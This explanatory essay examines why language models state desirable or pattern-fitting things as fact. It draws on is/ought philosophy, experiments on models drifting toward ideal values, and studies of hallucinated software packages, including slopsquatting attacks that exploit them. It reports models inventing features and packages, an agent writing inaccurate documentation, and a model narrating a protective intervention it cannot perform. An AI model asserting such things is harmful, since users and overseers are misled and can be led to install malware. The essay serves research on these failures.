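# How language models mistake what should be true for what is true

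## What it means to confuse "should be" with "is"

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state as fact something that would be sensible or welcome but does not exist, such as a software feature, a court ruling, a company policy or a finished piece of work. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot how to export two years of notes from a small note-taking app. The chatbot might tell her to open Settings, tap "Export all notes" and choose between PDF and plain text. That would be a sensible feature for the app to have, but it has never had it.

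The answer is wrong because it describes the app as it should be. The model may be biased toward describing things as they ought to be. Or it may have had no information about this app and guessed that it had an export button because most note-taking apps have one. A single case fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart takes evidence from many cases and some care with the word "should".

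### Is and ought

A descriptive claim, such as "The app has an export button," is about how things are, and evidence can show it to be true or false. A normative claim, such as "The app ought to have an export button," is about how things should be. An empty Settings menu refutes the descriptive claim but not the normative one, and if anything it strengthens the case that the app should have the button.

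Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a sentence describes what is or prescribes what should be. As Morscher (2016), in *The Descriptive-Normative Dichotomy and the So Called Naturalistic Fallacy*, points out, "Nobody is smoking in this room" is a ban when a security guard says it with a stern look, and a report when someone says it to an inspector. He distinguishes the two with a test from the philosopher John Searle, which is whether the words or the world should be changed when they disagree. Suppose a shopping list and a supermarket bill both show two bottles of beer and a melon, but the conveyor belt holds three bottles and no melon. The shopper corrects the mismatch by changing what is on the belt, while the cashier corrects it by changing the bill. The list is therefore normative and the bill descriptive, even though their wording is identical.

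Programs that learn from text can't see a speaker's expression, which could help them tell whether a sentence says what is true or what should be. For example, "Users can export their notes at any time" might come from the manual of a real product or from the design brief for one that nobody built.

David Hume gave the classic warning about moving from "is" to "ought". In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", different from the one that "is" expresses. *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences* (Quintelier and Zijlstra, 2014) sets out the standard reading, that no deductively valid argument leads from premises without an "ought" to a conclusion with a non-trivial one. Scholars dispute whether Hume himself held this view, now called Hume's law. Adding an "ought" premise can make an argument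 from "is" to "ought" valid. For example, "most people want to export their notes" implies "apps ought to offer export" only if we add that apps ought to offer what most people want.

The chatbot's error, if it belongs to this family at all, runs the other way, from "ought" to "is". The microbiologist Bernard Davis named this reverse step the moralistic fallacy in 1978, in a guest editorial for *Nature* reprinted in his collection *Storm Over Biology* (1986). An earlier editorial in the journal had suggested limiting research on human behavioural genetics because the results might threaten social values. Davis replied that blocking a line of inquiry on moral grounds freezes knowledge at its current state, and so becomes "an illogical effort to derive an 'is' from an 'ought'". He was criticising people who block inquiry, but later writers use the term more broadly, for any conclusion that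 something is so because it would be good, or not so because it would be bad. An example is the argument that war cannot be part of human nature because it is terrible.

In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, Elqayam and Evans (2011) criticise fellow psychologists for an "ought-is" inference, in which a researcher sees someone give the logically correct answer and concludes that the person must have reached it by analytic reasoning.

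Inferring "is" from "ought" is sometimes reasonable. Quintelier and Zijlstra distinguish deductive inferences from defeasible ones, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. "It looks red, so it is red" is a decent inference until we learn that the object is under a red lamp. They discuss inferences from "is" to "ought", but the distinction also applies in the other direction. People who make apps want customers, so the usefulness of an export button is a weak reason to expect one. Similarly, the people who write laws and company policies at least sometimes aim for sensible results. A model's tendency to assert what would be sensible would therefore often produce true statements, which makes the tendency harder to spot. The chatbot's mistake was to state a weak expectation as confidently as if it had the app's manual.

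### Three senses of "should"

"The streets ought to be wet because it is raining" makes a prediction, while "You ought to carry an umbrella" gives advice. Quintelier and Zijlstra use this pair to show that even "ought" is sometimes descriptive. "The app should have an export button" can likewise mean two things. The button is *regular* if it fits the usual pattern, because other apps of the kind have one, and *desirable* if it would be good to have. Chatbots also often encounter a third sense, which is easier to miss. Something is *requested* if the asker wants or assumes it. For example, "How do I export my notes?" assumes that the app can export notes. An untrue assumption built into a question is called a false premise, and a model can go along with one whether or not the feature would be good to have.

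People also confuse what is common with what is desirable. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a model built to judge everyday moral situations, notes that "normative" means "prescriptive" to philosophers but has another meaning in social science. It adds that beliefs about what most people do affect moral judgment, so someone who thinks others generally avoid an action is more likely to call it wrong.

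In the case of the woman and her notes, as often happens, all three senses favour the same false answer. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes models that respond to a vulnerable user in a volatile situation by narrating an intervention they cannot carry out. Help would be good and the user is asking for it, so the behaviour alone cannot show which of the two produced it. The paper denies that the behaviour reduces to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It hypothesizes that whoever deployed the model gave it a protective role without specifying the limits of its capabilities, and that the model filled in what was left unspecified.

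The asker could instead be a journalist who is writing a hostile review and hopes to hear that the app traps its users. If the journalist asks whether the app can export notes, the requested answer is "no". The regular answer might be "yes, on the paid plan", because most such apps work that way. The desirable answer is "yes, free, in a format that any other program can open". If the company in fact emails a file to anyone who writes to its support desk, all three answers are false, and the one the model gives is a clue to what produced it.

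Real errors also sometimes reflect what is usual much more than what is desirable. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of software that pulls data out of medical papers, reports that models with extra training on reports of randomised controlled trials supplied the details one would expect in such a trial even when the document was not a trial report. Those details are typical of trial reports, but inventing them for a trial that never took place benefits nobody.

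### Where a model's statements come from

A language model predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document in a fitting style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between answers to steer the model toward the kind they prefer.

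A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written code, counts a call to a non-existent software library as a hallucination but treats a syntax error as more like bad grammar. It takes its definition from a textbook by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, who write that models "sometimes make up answers that sound reasonable". If researchers use the term only for errors that sound reasonable, then hallucinations sound reasonable partly by definition, which makes this weak evidence that models tend toward sensible answers.

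*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false answer that involves no "should". The researchers asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows rules, but it can't work out a person's birthday from his name. A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower bound for a simplified setting, in which a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It makes few errors on capital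 cities, which appear many times.

Readers can't tell from an answer how strongly the model favored it over the alternatives. A model may put nearly all the probability on one name for a capital city and spread it across the whole calendar for an obscure birthday, yet "15 June" looks just as certain as "Paris". Similarly, "Open Settings" reads the same whether the training text contained this app's manual a hundred times or only the manuals of forty other apps. Kalai and colleagues cite research that finds signals of accuracy and uncertainty inside models, so some trace of the difference may remain there, but it doesn't appear in the answer's wording. A model can also decline to answer, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable for this reason.

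### Four explanations and the unwelcome falsehood

At least four things could explain the imaginary export button. We can compare them by looking at falsehoods that are plausible but unwelcome. For example, a model might falsely say that the free version of the app deletes notes after a year without use.

The explanation that makes this subject interesting is a *desirability effect*, in which a model is more likely to assert something because it would be good, with its truth, familiarity, regularity and fit to the request held fixed. If models have this effect, they should state welcome falsehoods more often than equally plausible unwelcome ones, even when the question is neutral. For example, a model should be more likely to invent a welcome export button than an unwelcome deletion rule.

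If models only extend regular patterns, they should invent the deletion rule as readily as the export button when the two are equally common in similar apps. They should also often invent other unwelcome features that are standard, such as fees, waiting periods and storage limits.

*Agreement with the request* predicts that whether a model states an unwelcome falsehood depends on what the user asks. A model would state the false deletion rule when asked "How long do I have before the app deletes my notes?" but not when asked "Are my notes safe?"

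According to the *plain guessing* account, models make errors mostly where they have little training text, and their wrong answers are good or bad in the same proportion as the plausible answers. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named a closed-end investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of these seems to describe how things ought to be.

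Guessing and pattern extension overlap, since a guess has to be based on something. They differ most clearly when the model has the right information but follows the pattern anyway. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software documentation, describes an agent that made this mistake while documenting Helm, a tool for installing and upgrading software. The agent wrote that version 4 uses a certain method by default for both installations and upgrades. In fact, the default applies only to new installations, and software first installed under version 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this exception correctly later in the same document, so the error was not due to ignorance. The audit found technical inaccuracies like this one in 36.6% of submissions and fabricated content, such as non-existent commands, in only 6.1%.

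Everyday complaints are a bad way to choose between the four, because users tend not to notice when bad news is false. A user who hears about an export button that doesn't exist looks for it and complains, but one who hears, wrongly, that she can't export her notes copies them out by hand and doesn't discover the error.

A controlled measurement would help, and Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, come close to attempting one, though with probabilities in place of factual statements. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. Their score is

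Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and they read a positive score as optimism. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out negative, at −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the odds, the skew disappeared.

The formula does not support that reading. It can be rearranged as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping success and failure does not change the score. A model that gives a fair bet an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure is far too optimistic, yet it scores 0. The example in the paper's abstract, 70% for success and 15% for failure, scores −15, which would count as pessimism.

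A positive score means that the two estimates add up to more than 100. The simplest reading is that the model raises its estimate for whichever outcome the question names, which is closer to agreement with the request than to a desirability effect. Cho and Koshiyama tested for sycophancy by changing the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "your friend", and the score moved by less than two points in the two models they tried. But that test can't rule out a habit of going along with the named outcome. They also compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs, so it clearly changes how models answer such questions. Testing whether models lean toward the good outcome would require scenarios whose true odds the experimenter knows and the model has to estimate.

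## Why a model's typical example drifts toward the ideal

If a language model's idea of a typical note-taking app is better than the apps people use, its guesses about an unfamiliar app will be too favorable. Psychologists first found a similar drift toward the ideal in people, and one research group has since looked for it in language models with nearly the same experiments.

### What people call normal

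People use "normal" to mean common, but also to mean something closer to "acceptable". In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television per day. Some people estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. For television, the answers were 4.0 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for the normal amount. In 15 of the 20 cases, the normal amount was on the ideal side of the average. Each person answered only one kind of question, so nobody could have arrived at a normal amount by averaging their own answers to the other two.

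Bear and Knobe then repeated the test with an object nobody had opinions about, an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars, for one second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and a few long ones, and others saw the reverse. They set the best length at random for each person. Afterwards, people moved a slider to make either a normal stagnar or an average one. Of the normal stagnars, 73% fell on the ideal side of the average. The average stagnars showed no pull toward the ideal (if anything, they were slightly off in the other direction), so faulty memory of the lengths doesn't explain the result.

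The same thing happens when people name the first number that occurs to them. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) collected such numbers for 40 everyday quantities, and for 29 of those quantities the numbers fell on the ideal side of the average. They also told 400 people about "flubbing", a made-up hobby, and showed them how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed that week, with a health grade for each amount. The first number that came to mind averaged 33.8 minutes when less flubbing was healthier and 60.5 when more was healthier. People's estimates of the average also differed, but much less, at 40.8 and 49.5 minutes.

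A simple rule fitted these answers well. The chance that an amount x comes to mind is roughly proportional to how common it is multiplied by how good it is:

P(x) ∝ frequency(x) × goodness(x)

Suppose 20% of people flub for 70 minutes and 10% flub for 30 minutes, and that 70 minutes has a goodness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 30 minutes has a goodness of 0.8. Multiplying how common each time is by its goodness gives 0.04 for 70 minutes and 0.08 for 30 minutes, so 30 minutes is twice as likely to come to mind although it is half as common. A rule that added the two factors fitted worse. An amount generally has to be both common and good to come to mind, which is why nobody answers with a very good amount that they have never seen.

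Bear and colleagues also tested whether any extra information, even if it had nothing to do with goodness, would distract people from the frequencies. They gave some participants the altitude at which each person had flubbed instead of a health label. With health labels that favoured less flubbing, the first numbers averaged 34.6, and with the matching altitude labels they averaged 41.2. The altitude group's first numbers were also below its estimate of the average, 45.1, but a gap that small could be chance in a group of about 50 people. Goodness therefore had an effect of its own, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of altitude.

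However, what comes to mind is not the same as what people believe. Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025), in *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”*, told children and adults whether longer or shorter versions of a fictional tool were better. They asked participants for the first length that came to mind and to predict the result of a random draw. The adults' first answers drifted toward the ideal but their predictions did not. In children aged six to nine, both drifted. Adults can evidently set the ideal aside when asked about facts, and a model that can't do this would mistake what should be true for what is true.

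### The glubbing experiment

In *Exploring Value Biases* (2024, expanded in April 2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues gave the "flubbing" experiment to language models, changing the word to "glubbing". Their prompt describes glubbing as a hobby and lists the weekly hours of 100 people, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. The hours are drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. In one version, doctors advise people to glub as much as possible, and high numbers get the best grades. In the other, doctors warn of serious health risks, and low numbers get the best grades. The prompt ends by asking for a sample number of glubbing hours or, in separate runs, the average.

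GPT-4 reported an average close to 45 in both versions, but its samples averaged 46.7 when high numbers were good and 36.5 when low numbers were good. Its samples drifted toward the better numbers even though it could work out the average from the list.

The drift was five times as large downward as upward, 8.5 hours against 1.7. The difference may come from the wording of Sivaprasad and colleagues' two stories, since one recommends a hobby and the other uses stronger language to warn of serious health risks.

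The request for "a sample number" is also a little vague. After a paragraph of medical advice, a model could take it as a request for a sensible number of hours, and then a healthy answer would not be a mistake. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried about a dozen other wordings. When they asked for the hours of a person and added that the sample should follow the distribution, GPT-4's answers averaged 47.8 in the high-is-good version and 42.9 in the low-is-good version, against reported averages of about 45. The drift shrank in the low-is-good version but did not disappear. When they told the model in that version not to choose numbers lower than the likely ones, its samples still averaged 40.4. In this respect GPT-4's answers look more like those of the children in Kominsky and colleagues' study than those of the adults.

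Other models gave similar results, with two exceptions. All six models in this comparison reported averages of about 45, and their samples averaged as follows:

| Model | Low hours graded best | Neutral version | High hours graded best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (always choosing the likeliest word) | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-70b | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
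| Llama-2-7b | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7b | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |

Mistral-7b and Mixtral, both made by Mistral, gave numbers above the average even when low numbers were good. Mixtral's shift was statistically significant, and the paper counts it as support for the theory even though it was in the wrong direction. Still, all six models gave numbers 7 to 11 hours higher when high numbers were good than when low numbers were good.

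The effect also appeared with ten other nonsense names for the hobby and with lists of much larger numbers. With lists centred on 45, 145 and so on up to 545, GPT-4's samples were always above the mean when high numbers were good and below it when low numbers were good. But the size of the drift varied erratically, from 1 to 44 hours upward and from 1 to 31 downward, so the experiment is better evidence that the drift exists than of how large it is.

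This is close to a direct test for a desirability effect. The distribution and the request are the same in both versions, and nobody has written about glubbing before, so familiarity can't favour one answer. The model also has the actual hours of 100 people, so its answer isn't a reasonable inference from what doctors recommend to what people do. However, the neutral version gives the best grades to numbers in the middle, so unlike the altitude labels in the human study, it can't show whether models would also drift toward one end of a list when the labels there have nothing to do with goodness.

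A further gap is that choosing an example differs from stating a fact. One small experiment in the paper's appendix comes nearer to a factual question. Sivaprasad and colleagues had a model act as a critic and score how likely each sampled number was to belong to the distribution. When low numbers were good, the scores correlated with the numbers at −0.65, so the critic tended to rate lower numbers as more likely. It should have done the opposite, because most of the samples in this version were already too low and the higher ones were nearer the middle of the bell curve. When high numbers were good, the correlation was +0.22, but we can conclude little from this because a critic they describe as unbiased gave +0.45 in the same version. At least when low numbers were good, the drift seems to have affected a judgment of what is likely as well as the choice of an example.

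### Five hundred real quantities

Real quantities are harder to study than glubbing because nobody gives the model a list. Sivaprasad and colleagues wrote questions about 500 of them, from hours of television to parking tickets and trees planted. They asked each model for the average amount, the ideal amount and, in a third question, simply the amount ("What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?"). They treated the answer to the third question as the sample and scored it with

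α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where A is the average, I the ideal and S the sample. The sign term is +1 when the ideal is below the average and −1 when it is above. A positive α therefore always means that the sample is on the ideal side of the average.

In one medical case, a patient had fever, chills, shortness of breath and skin sores. GPT-4 gave an average recovery time (A) of 4.1 weeks, an ideal of 2.5 weeks and a sample (S) of 2.7 weeks. The ideal is below the average, so α is A − S, which is +1.4. If the sample had been 5 weeks, α would have been −0.9.

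Of the 500 quantities, ten questions failed, and for 46 GPT-4 gave the same number as average and ideal. In the other 444 cases, α was positive 304 times, or 68%, meaning the sample fell on the ideal side of the average. If each sample were equally likely to fall on either side, a count that lopsided would almost never happen.

They also ran the questions on five pairs of Llama models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it with post-training. The share of samples on the ideal side was:

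| Model | Base | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 54% | 61% |
| Llama-2-13b | 61% | 64% |
| Llama-2-70b | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8b | 61% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70b | 73% | 78% |

Every base model was above 50%, although the smallest one's excess could be due to chance. Post-training added 3 to 11 percentage points. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the drift starts in pretraining and that RLHF makes it worse, perhaps because people reward answers that sound good. They also note that the drift tends to grow with model size.

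### Most people drink less than the average

There is a simpler way to get 68%. Suppose ten people have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 16 sugary drinks a week. The last two people raise the mean to 4, but seven of the ten drink less than that. The ideal number of sugary drinks is presumably zero. So if a model picks one of these people at random, its answer will be on the ideal side of the mean 70% of the time, even with no pull toward the ideal.

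Many real quantities have a long tail of high values. Most people get no parking tickets in a given year, while a few get many. Tax fraud, lost tempers and missed flights follow the same pattern. The problem arises whenever less of such a quantity would be better.

For GPT-4, each sample was the average of ten answers. Averaging protects the result only if the answers vary as much as the people do. In that case, the average for ten drinkers would fall below the mean of 4 only slightly more than half the time. But models tend to repeat themselves. In the glubbing experiment, for instance, GPT-3.5's samples had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 hours, although a typical list of glubbers ran from 16 hours to 82. If a model gives roughly the same typical value each time, the natural choice for the drinkers is the median of 2, and averaging ten such answers still gives a number below the mean.

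The objection would matter less if the ideal were above the average about as often as below it, because a long tail of high values would then work against the theory in half the cases. The paper doesn't give the values for the 500 quantities, and its "full list" of them has fewer than 300 entries. Its appendix does give values for 36 quantities from the first version, most of them borrowed from Bear and colleagues. GPT-4's ideal is below its average for 30 of the 36. For the other six, which include exercise and sleep, the sample moved toward the ideal only twice. By contrast, the samples from people in Bear and colleagues' study moved toward the ideal in six of the seven cases where the ideal was above the average.

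A worse problem with those 36 answers is that many of them are about 3. The first version asked GPT-4 to be spontaneous and enter the first number that came to mind, and GPT-4 answered that a person eats 3.7 calories a day, sleeps 3.2 hours a night and cheats on taxes by $2.88. A program that answered "3" to every question would have put 26 of the 36 answers on the ideal side of the average, two more than the 24 that the first version took as significant evidence of a bias.

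The revised version dropped the request for a spontaneous number when it moved to 500 quantities, which may well have solved this problem, but it kept the old answers for a comparison with people. For each quantity, Sivaprasad and colleagues divided α by the distance between the average and the ideal, so that 0 means no drift and 1 means that the sample reached the ideal. GPT-4's scores and people's had a correlation of −0.02, and they infer that the model's values don't match human values. But the scores measure drift, and if the model's samples were mostly about 3 whatever the question, we should expect no correlation even if its ideals matched ours exactly.

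People's ideals and GPT-4's are often close. People's ideal was 1.6 hours of television, 1,900 calories and 35 minutes of social media a day, and GPT-4's was 1.9 hours, 2,000 calories and 30 minutes. The clearest difference is that GPT-4 was stricter about bad things. It gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 quantities, while people's answers averaged zero for only one, cheating on a partner. For the share of high-school students who drink underage, for example, people's average ideal was 14%.

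The glubbing experiment avoids these difficulties. Its amounts follow a bell curve, so the mean and median are the same. More importantly, the distribution has the same shape in both versions, while the grades are reversed. A long tail or a bias toward small numbers would shift the answers in the same direction in both versions, but GPT-4's answers shifted in opposite directions. Bear and Knobe's stagnar experiment has a similar safeguard for the human result, since some people saw tool lengths with a long tail toward longer tools, others saw a long tail toward shorter ones, and the best length was random.

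Skewed quantities might also explain part of the difference between the base and post-trained Llama models. Post-training could make a model give one typical number of parking tickets where the base model would give a wide range. That would raise the share of samples below the mean without ideals having any more influence on the model's answers. Comparing each sample with the model's estimate of the median, as well as the mean, would help separate the two explanations.

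### Patients, teachers and holidays

The drift could do harm where people act on a model's estimate. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate how many weeks a patient with four given symptoms would need before discharge. They also asked it for the average and ideal recovery times. They report that 26 of the 35 discharge estimates were on the ideal side of the average, which usually meant a shorter stay. A hospital relying on these estimates would send some patients home too early.

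The individual answers make the drift look less alarming. In seven of them, it is only about half a week. For example, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.5 weeks, then 12 as both the ideal and its estimate. This may only reflect a habit of giving averages as fractions and other figures as whole numbers. For one set of symptoms that suggests diabetes (thirst, frequent urination, fatigue and blurred vision), the estimate was 12 weeks, well above the average of 9.5. On the other hand, GPT-4 put the ideal recovery time above the average in four cases, and its estimate was above the average in all four. A long tail of slow recoveries can't explain this pattern, but a real pull toward the ideal would produce it, though four cases are too few to settle much.

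The last experiment may be the most relevant to invented product features because it used descriptions rather than numbers. Bear and Knobe wrote six short descriptions for each of eight categories, including grandmothers, dogs and cars. Some people rated how average each example was, others how ideal it was, and others how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example of its category it was. People rated a grandmother who bakes and reads but is sometimes grumpy as the most average, but they rated a sweeter one, who knits and tells stories, as more prototypical.

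Sivaprasad and colleagues gave the same descriptions to GPT-4. In 39 of the 46 cases they counted, its combined rating for how good, paradigmatic and prototypical the example was fell on the ideal side of its rating for how average it was. On a scale from 0 to 7, a two-month tour of Europe with a private limousine and a new cuisine every night got 0 as an average vacation and 5.5 as a prototypical one. A 25-year-old teacher who captivates every class and inspires all of her students to succeed got 1 as an average high-school teacher and 6.5 as a prototypical one. Another teacher, who basically knows the material but bores her students, got 4.5 on both.

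A long tail can't explain these ratings, because they don't involve quantities, but the wording could partly explain them. "Average" often means "mediocre", which doesn't describe an inspiring teacher, so a low rating for averageness may not mean that such teachers are rare. "Good example" can raise an inspiring teacher's rating because it sounds like praise. But "prototypical" is fairly neutral, and GPT-4 still rated the captivating teacher as more prototypical than the boring one.

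GPT-4 also didn't rate an example as prototypical just because it was good. It rated a hospital in a 50-storey skyscraper, where patients change floors as their stay goes on, 4.5 as an ideal hospital but only 1.5 as a prototypical one. A well-behaved toy dog with purple fur and gigantic ears got 4.5 as an ideal example and 1 as a prototypical one. The multiplication rule for people would predict roughly this pattern. It suggests that if the same drift leads models to invent features, those features should tend to be both common and good. An export button is both, so a model is likely to invent one. A model would seldom invent a button that exports notes as a hand-bound book, even though it might delight some users.

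All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and they may drift less or in different ways.

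## Software packages and functions that fit the pattern but do not exist

When a model invents an export button for a program that lacks one, we can't tell whether it did so because export buttons are common or because they are desirable. Package and function names avoid this problem, because fitting the usual naming pattern doesn't make a name more desirable. If models invent names that fit the pattern, then regularity alone can lead them to make false statements.

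A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers can download. Python programmers mostly get theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. The name used to install a Python package is usually the same as the name used to import it into a program. But the machine-learning library imported as "sklearn" is installed as "scikit-learn", and the image library imported as "cv2" is installed as "opencv-python".

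If a package's name appeared often enough in the training text, a model can reproduce it. Otherwise the model is likely to build a name from parts common in such names, perhaps the tool the package works with, a hyphen, and a word for the job. This works for regular names but fails for irregular ones like "opencv-python", which are as hard to guess as Kalai's birthday. A naming convention can also make a wrong name look more plausible than the alternatives, which doesn't happen with birthdays.

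Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write code for monitoring a server. It imported "@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http", which exists, and "@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger", which doesn't. Both names consist of "exporter", a kind of data and a destination. (Only the owners of the OpenTelemetry prefix can publish under it, so no outsider can register the invented name.)

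### How often models invent packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models name packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks written by another model from package descriptions, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from install commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the task called for. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were in neither the Python nor the JavaScript package registry. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

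The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. The second group looks like the birthday example. In the first group, making the model choose only its most likely words doesn't help, because the invented name is the most likely one.

Models can often identify invented packages when asked about them. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were valid, and three of them identified more than 75% of their own inventions. They may only be accepting famous packages and rejecting the rest. Still, a model that rejects a name when asked about it will write the same name into a program without comment.

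Only 0.17% of the invented Python package names belonged to packages that were once on PyPI and later disappeared. Another 8.7% are the names of real JavaScript packages, though some of these matches must be coincidences, since npm had 5.1 million packages and a sensible name has a good chance of being among them. Few of the names look like typing errors, as only 13.4% are within two characters of a real Python package. Almost half are at least six characters away, and Spracklen and colleagues think that names ten or more away probably share no theme with their nearest neighbour. But this measure only compares spelling, and it puts "cv2" 11 characters away from "opencv-python", which is the same library. A name can follow every convention and still be spelled very differently from any real one, so most of the invented names could still be extensions of a naming pattern even though they are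 unlikely to be misspellings.

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. In November he looked up the package names in the live registries, using two methods per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a package as invented only if it did not exist when the model named it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
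| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last by one measure and first by the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

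Churilov concludes that the newer models are level with the commercial models of 2024, and that the one open model in his set, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer an outlier. The comparison over time is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models to list packages, while Churilov took his from install commands and import statements. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. Churilov's models couldn't look anything up, whereas an agent that can search a registry or run the install command might discover its mistake.

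### The names that all five models invent

The five models invented 2,282 different names in total, and 104 of these came from all five. Those 104 names are less than 5% of the list but account for 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Independent random guesses would hardly ever agree this often, so something must lead different companies' models to the same wrong names.

One clue is that 54 of the 104 names are one character away from a registered package's name. Churilov had earlier used a threshold of two characters, but he dropped it because 81 of the 104 met it, which means little when PyPI alone has about 857,000 packages. The same worry applies, less strongly, to a threshold of one. It would help to know how many plausible names that no model suggested are also one character away from a real package's name.

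Churilov suggests two mechanisms but tests neither. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name or by its import name, and every company trains on much the same tutorials. The second is that models apply a naming convention too broadly. For example, programs that use the web framework Ember import modules with names like "@ember/service", and on npm a name of that form normally belongs to an installable package. Ember ships these modules only inside its main package, but models try to install them separately.

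In the first mechanism, the model repeats a wrong name that people really write. In the second, it produces a name that fits the usual naming pattern, even if nobody has ever written it. Searching a large public collection of web text for the 104 names would help distinguish the two.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper listed another 26 Python names as inventions of all five models, but these came only from correct import statements. The check had treated each import name as the package name, relying on the same regularity that misleads models. The corrected version uses a table of about 1,157 common import names and no longer counts a name as an invention if the table links it to a real package. Rarer mismatches still count as inventions, which may explain some of the gap between Python and JavaScript in the table. Churilov's own explanation, also untested, is that Python's naming habits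 are more varied and so offer more ways to build a plausible wrong name.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, ran into the same problem with a tool that flags suspicious packages. They report that mismatches between import and install names caused most of its mistakes, so they added a list of 24 known pairs. Half of the 179 names they still counted as invented turned out to be on PyPI already, and they took these to be low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. But the tool reads import statements, and it checks the list only when PyPI has no package under the name. Of the 90 flags on existing names, 54 were for "pil", "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage", which are the correct import names of popular libraries. Many of these flags were probably false alarms too.

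A related mistake is to count modules that come with the programming language, and so need no installation, as invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds an invention rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, or 32.3% if these modules are wrongly included.

### Slopsquatting

In slopsquatting, an attacker finds a nonexistent package name that models keep suggesting and publishes malicious code under it. The model's claim that the package exists then becomes true, and anyone who follows its advice installs the malware. Finding a name in the registry therefore shows only that someone has published something under it.

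Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a harmless trial in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months. The correct install name contained square brackets, but the models had written a hyphen instead.

Churilov's list of 104 package names that all five models invent was online by mistake for six months. In that time, people registered 1 of those names and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. Publishing the list made no visible difference to the registration rate, although with groups this small the study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10% or more. At least one of the 25 registered packages carried malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries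 had since removed.

### Functions, parameters and settings

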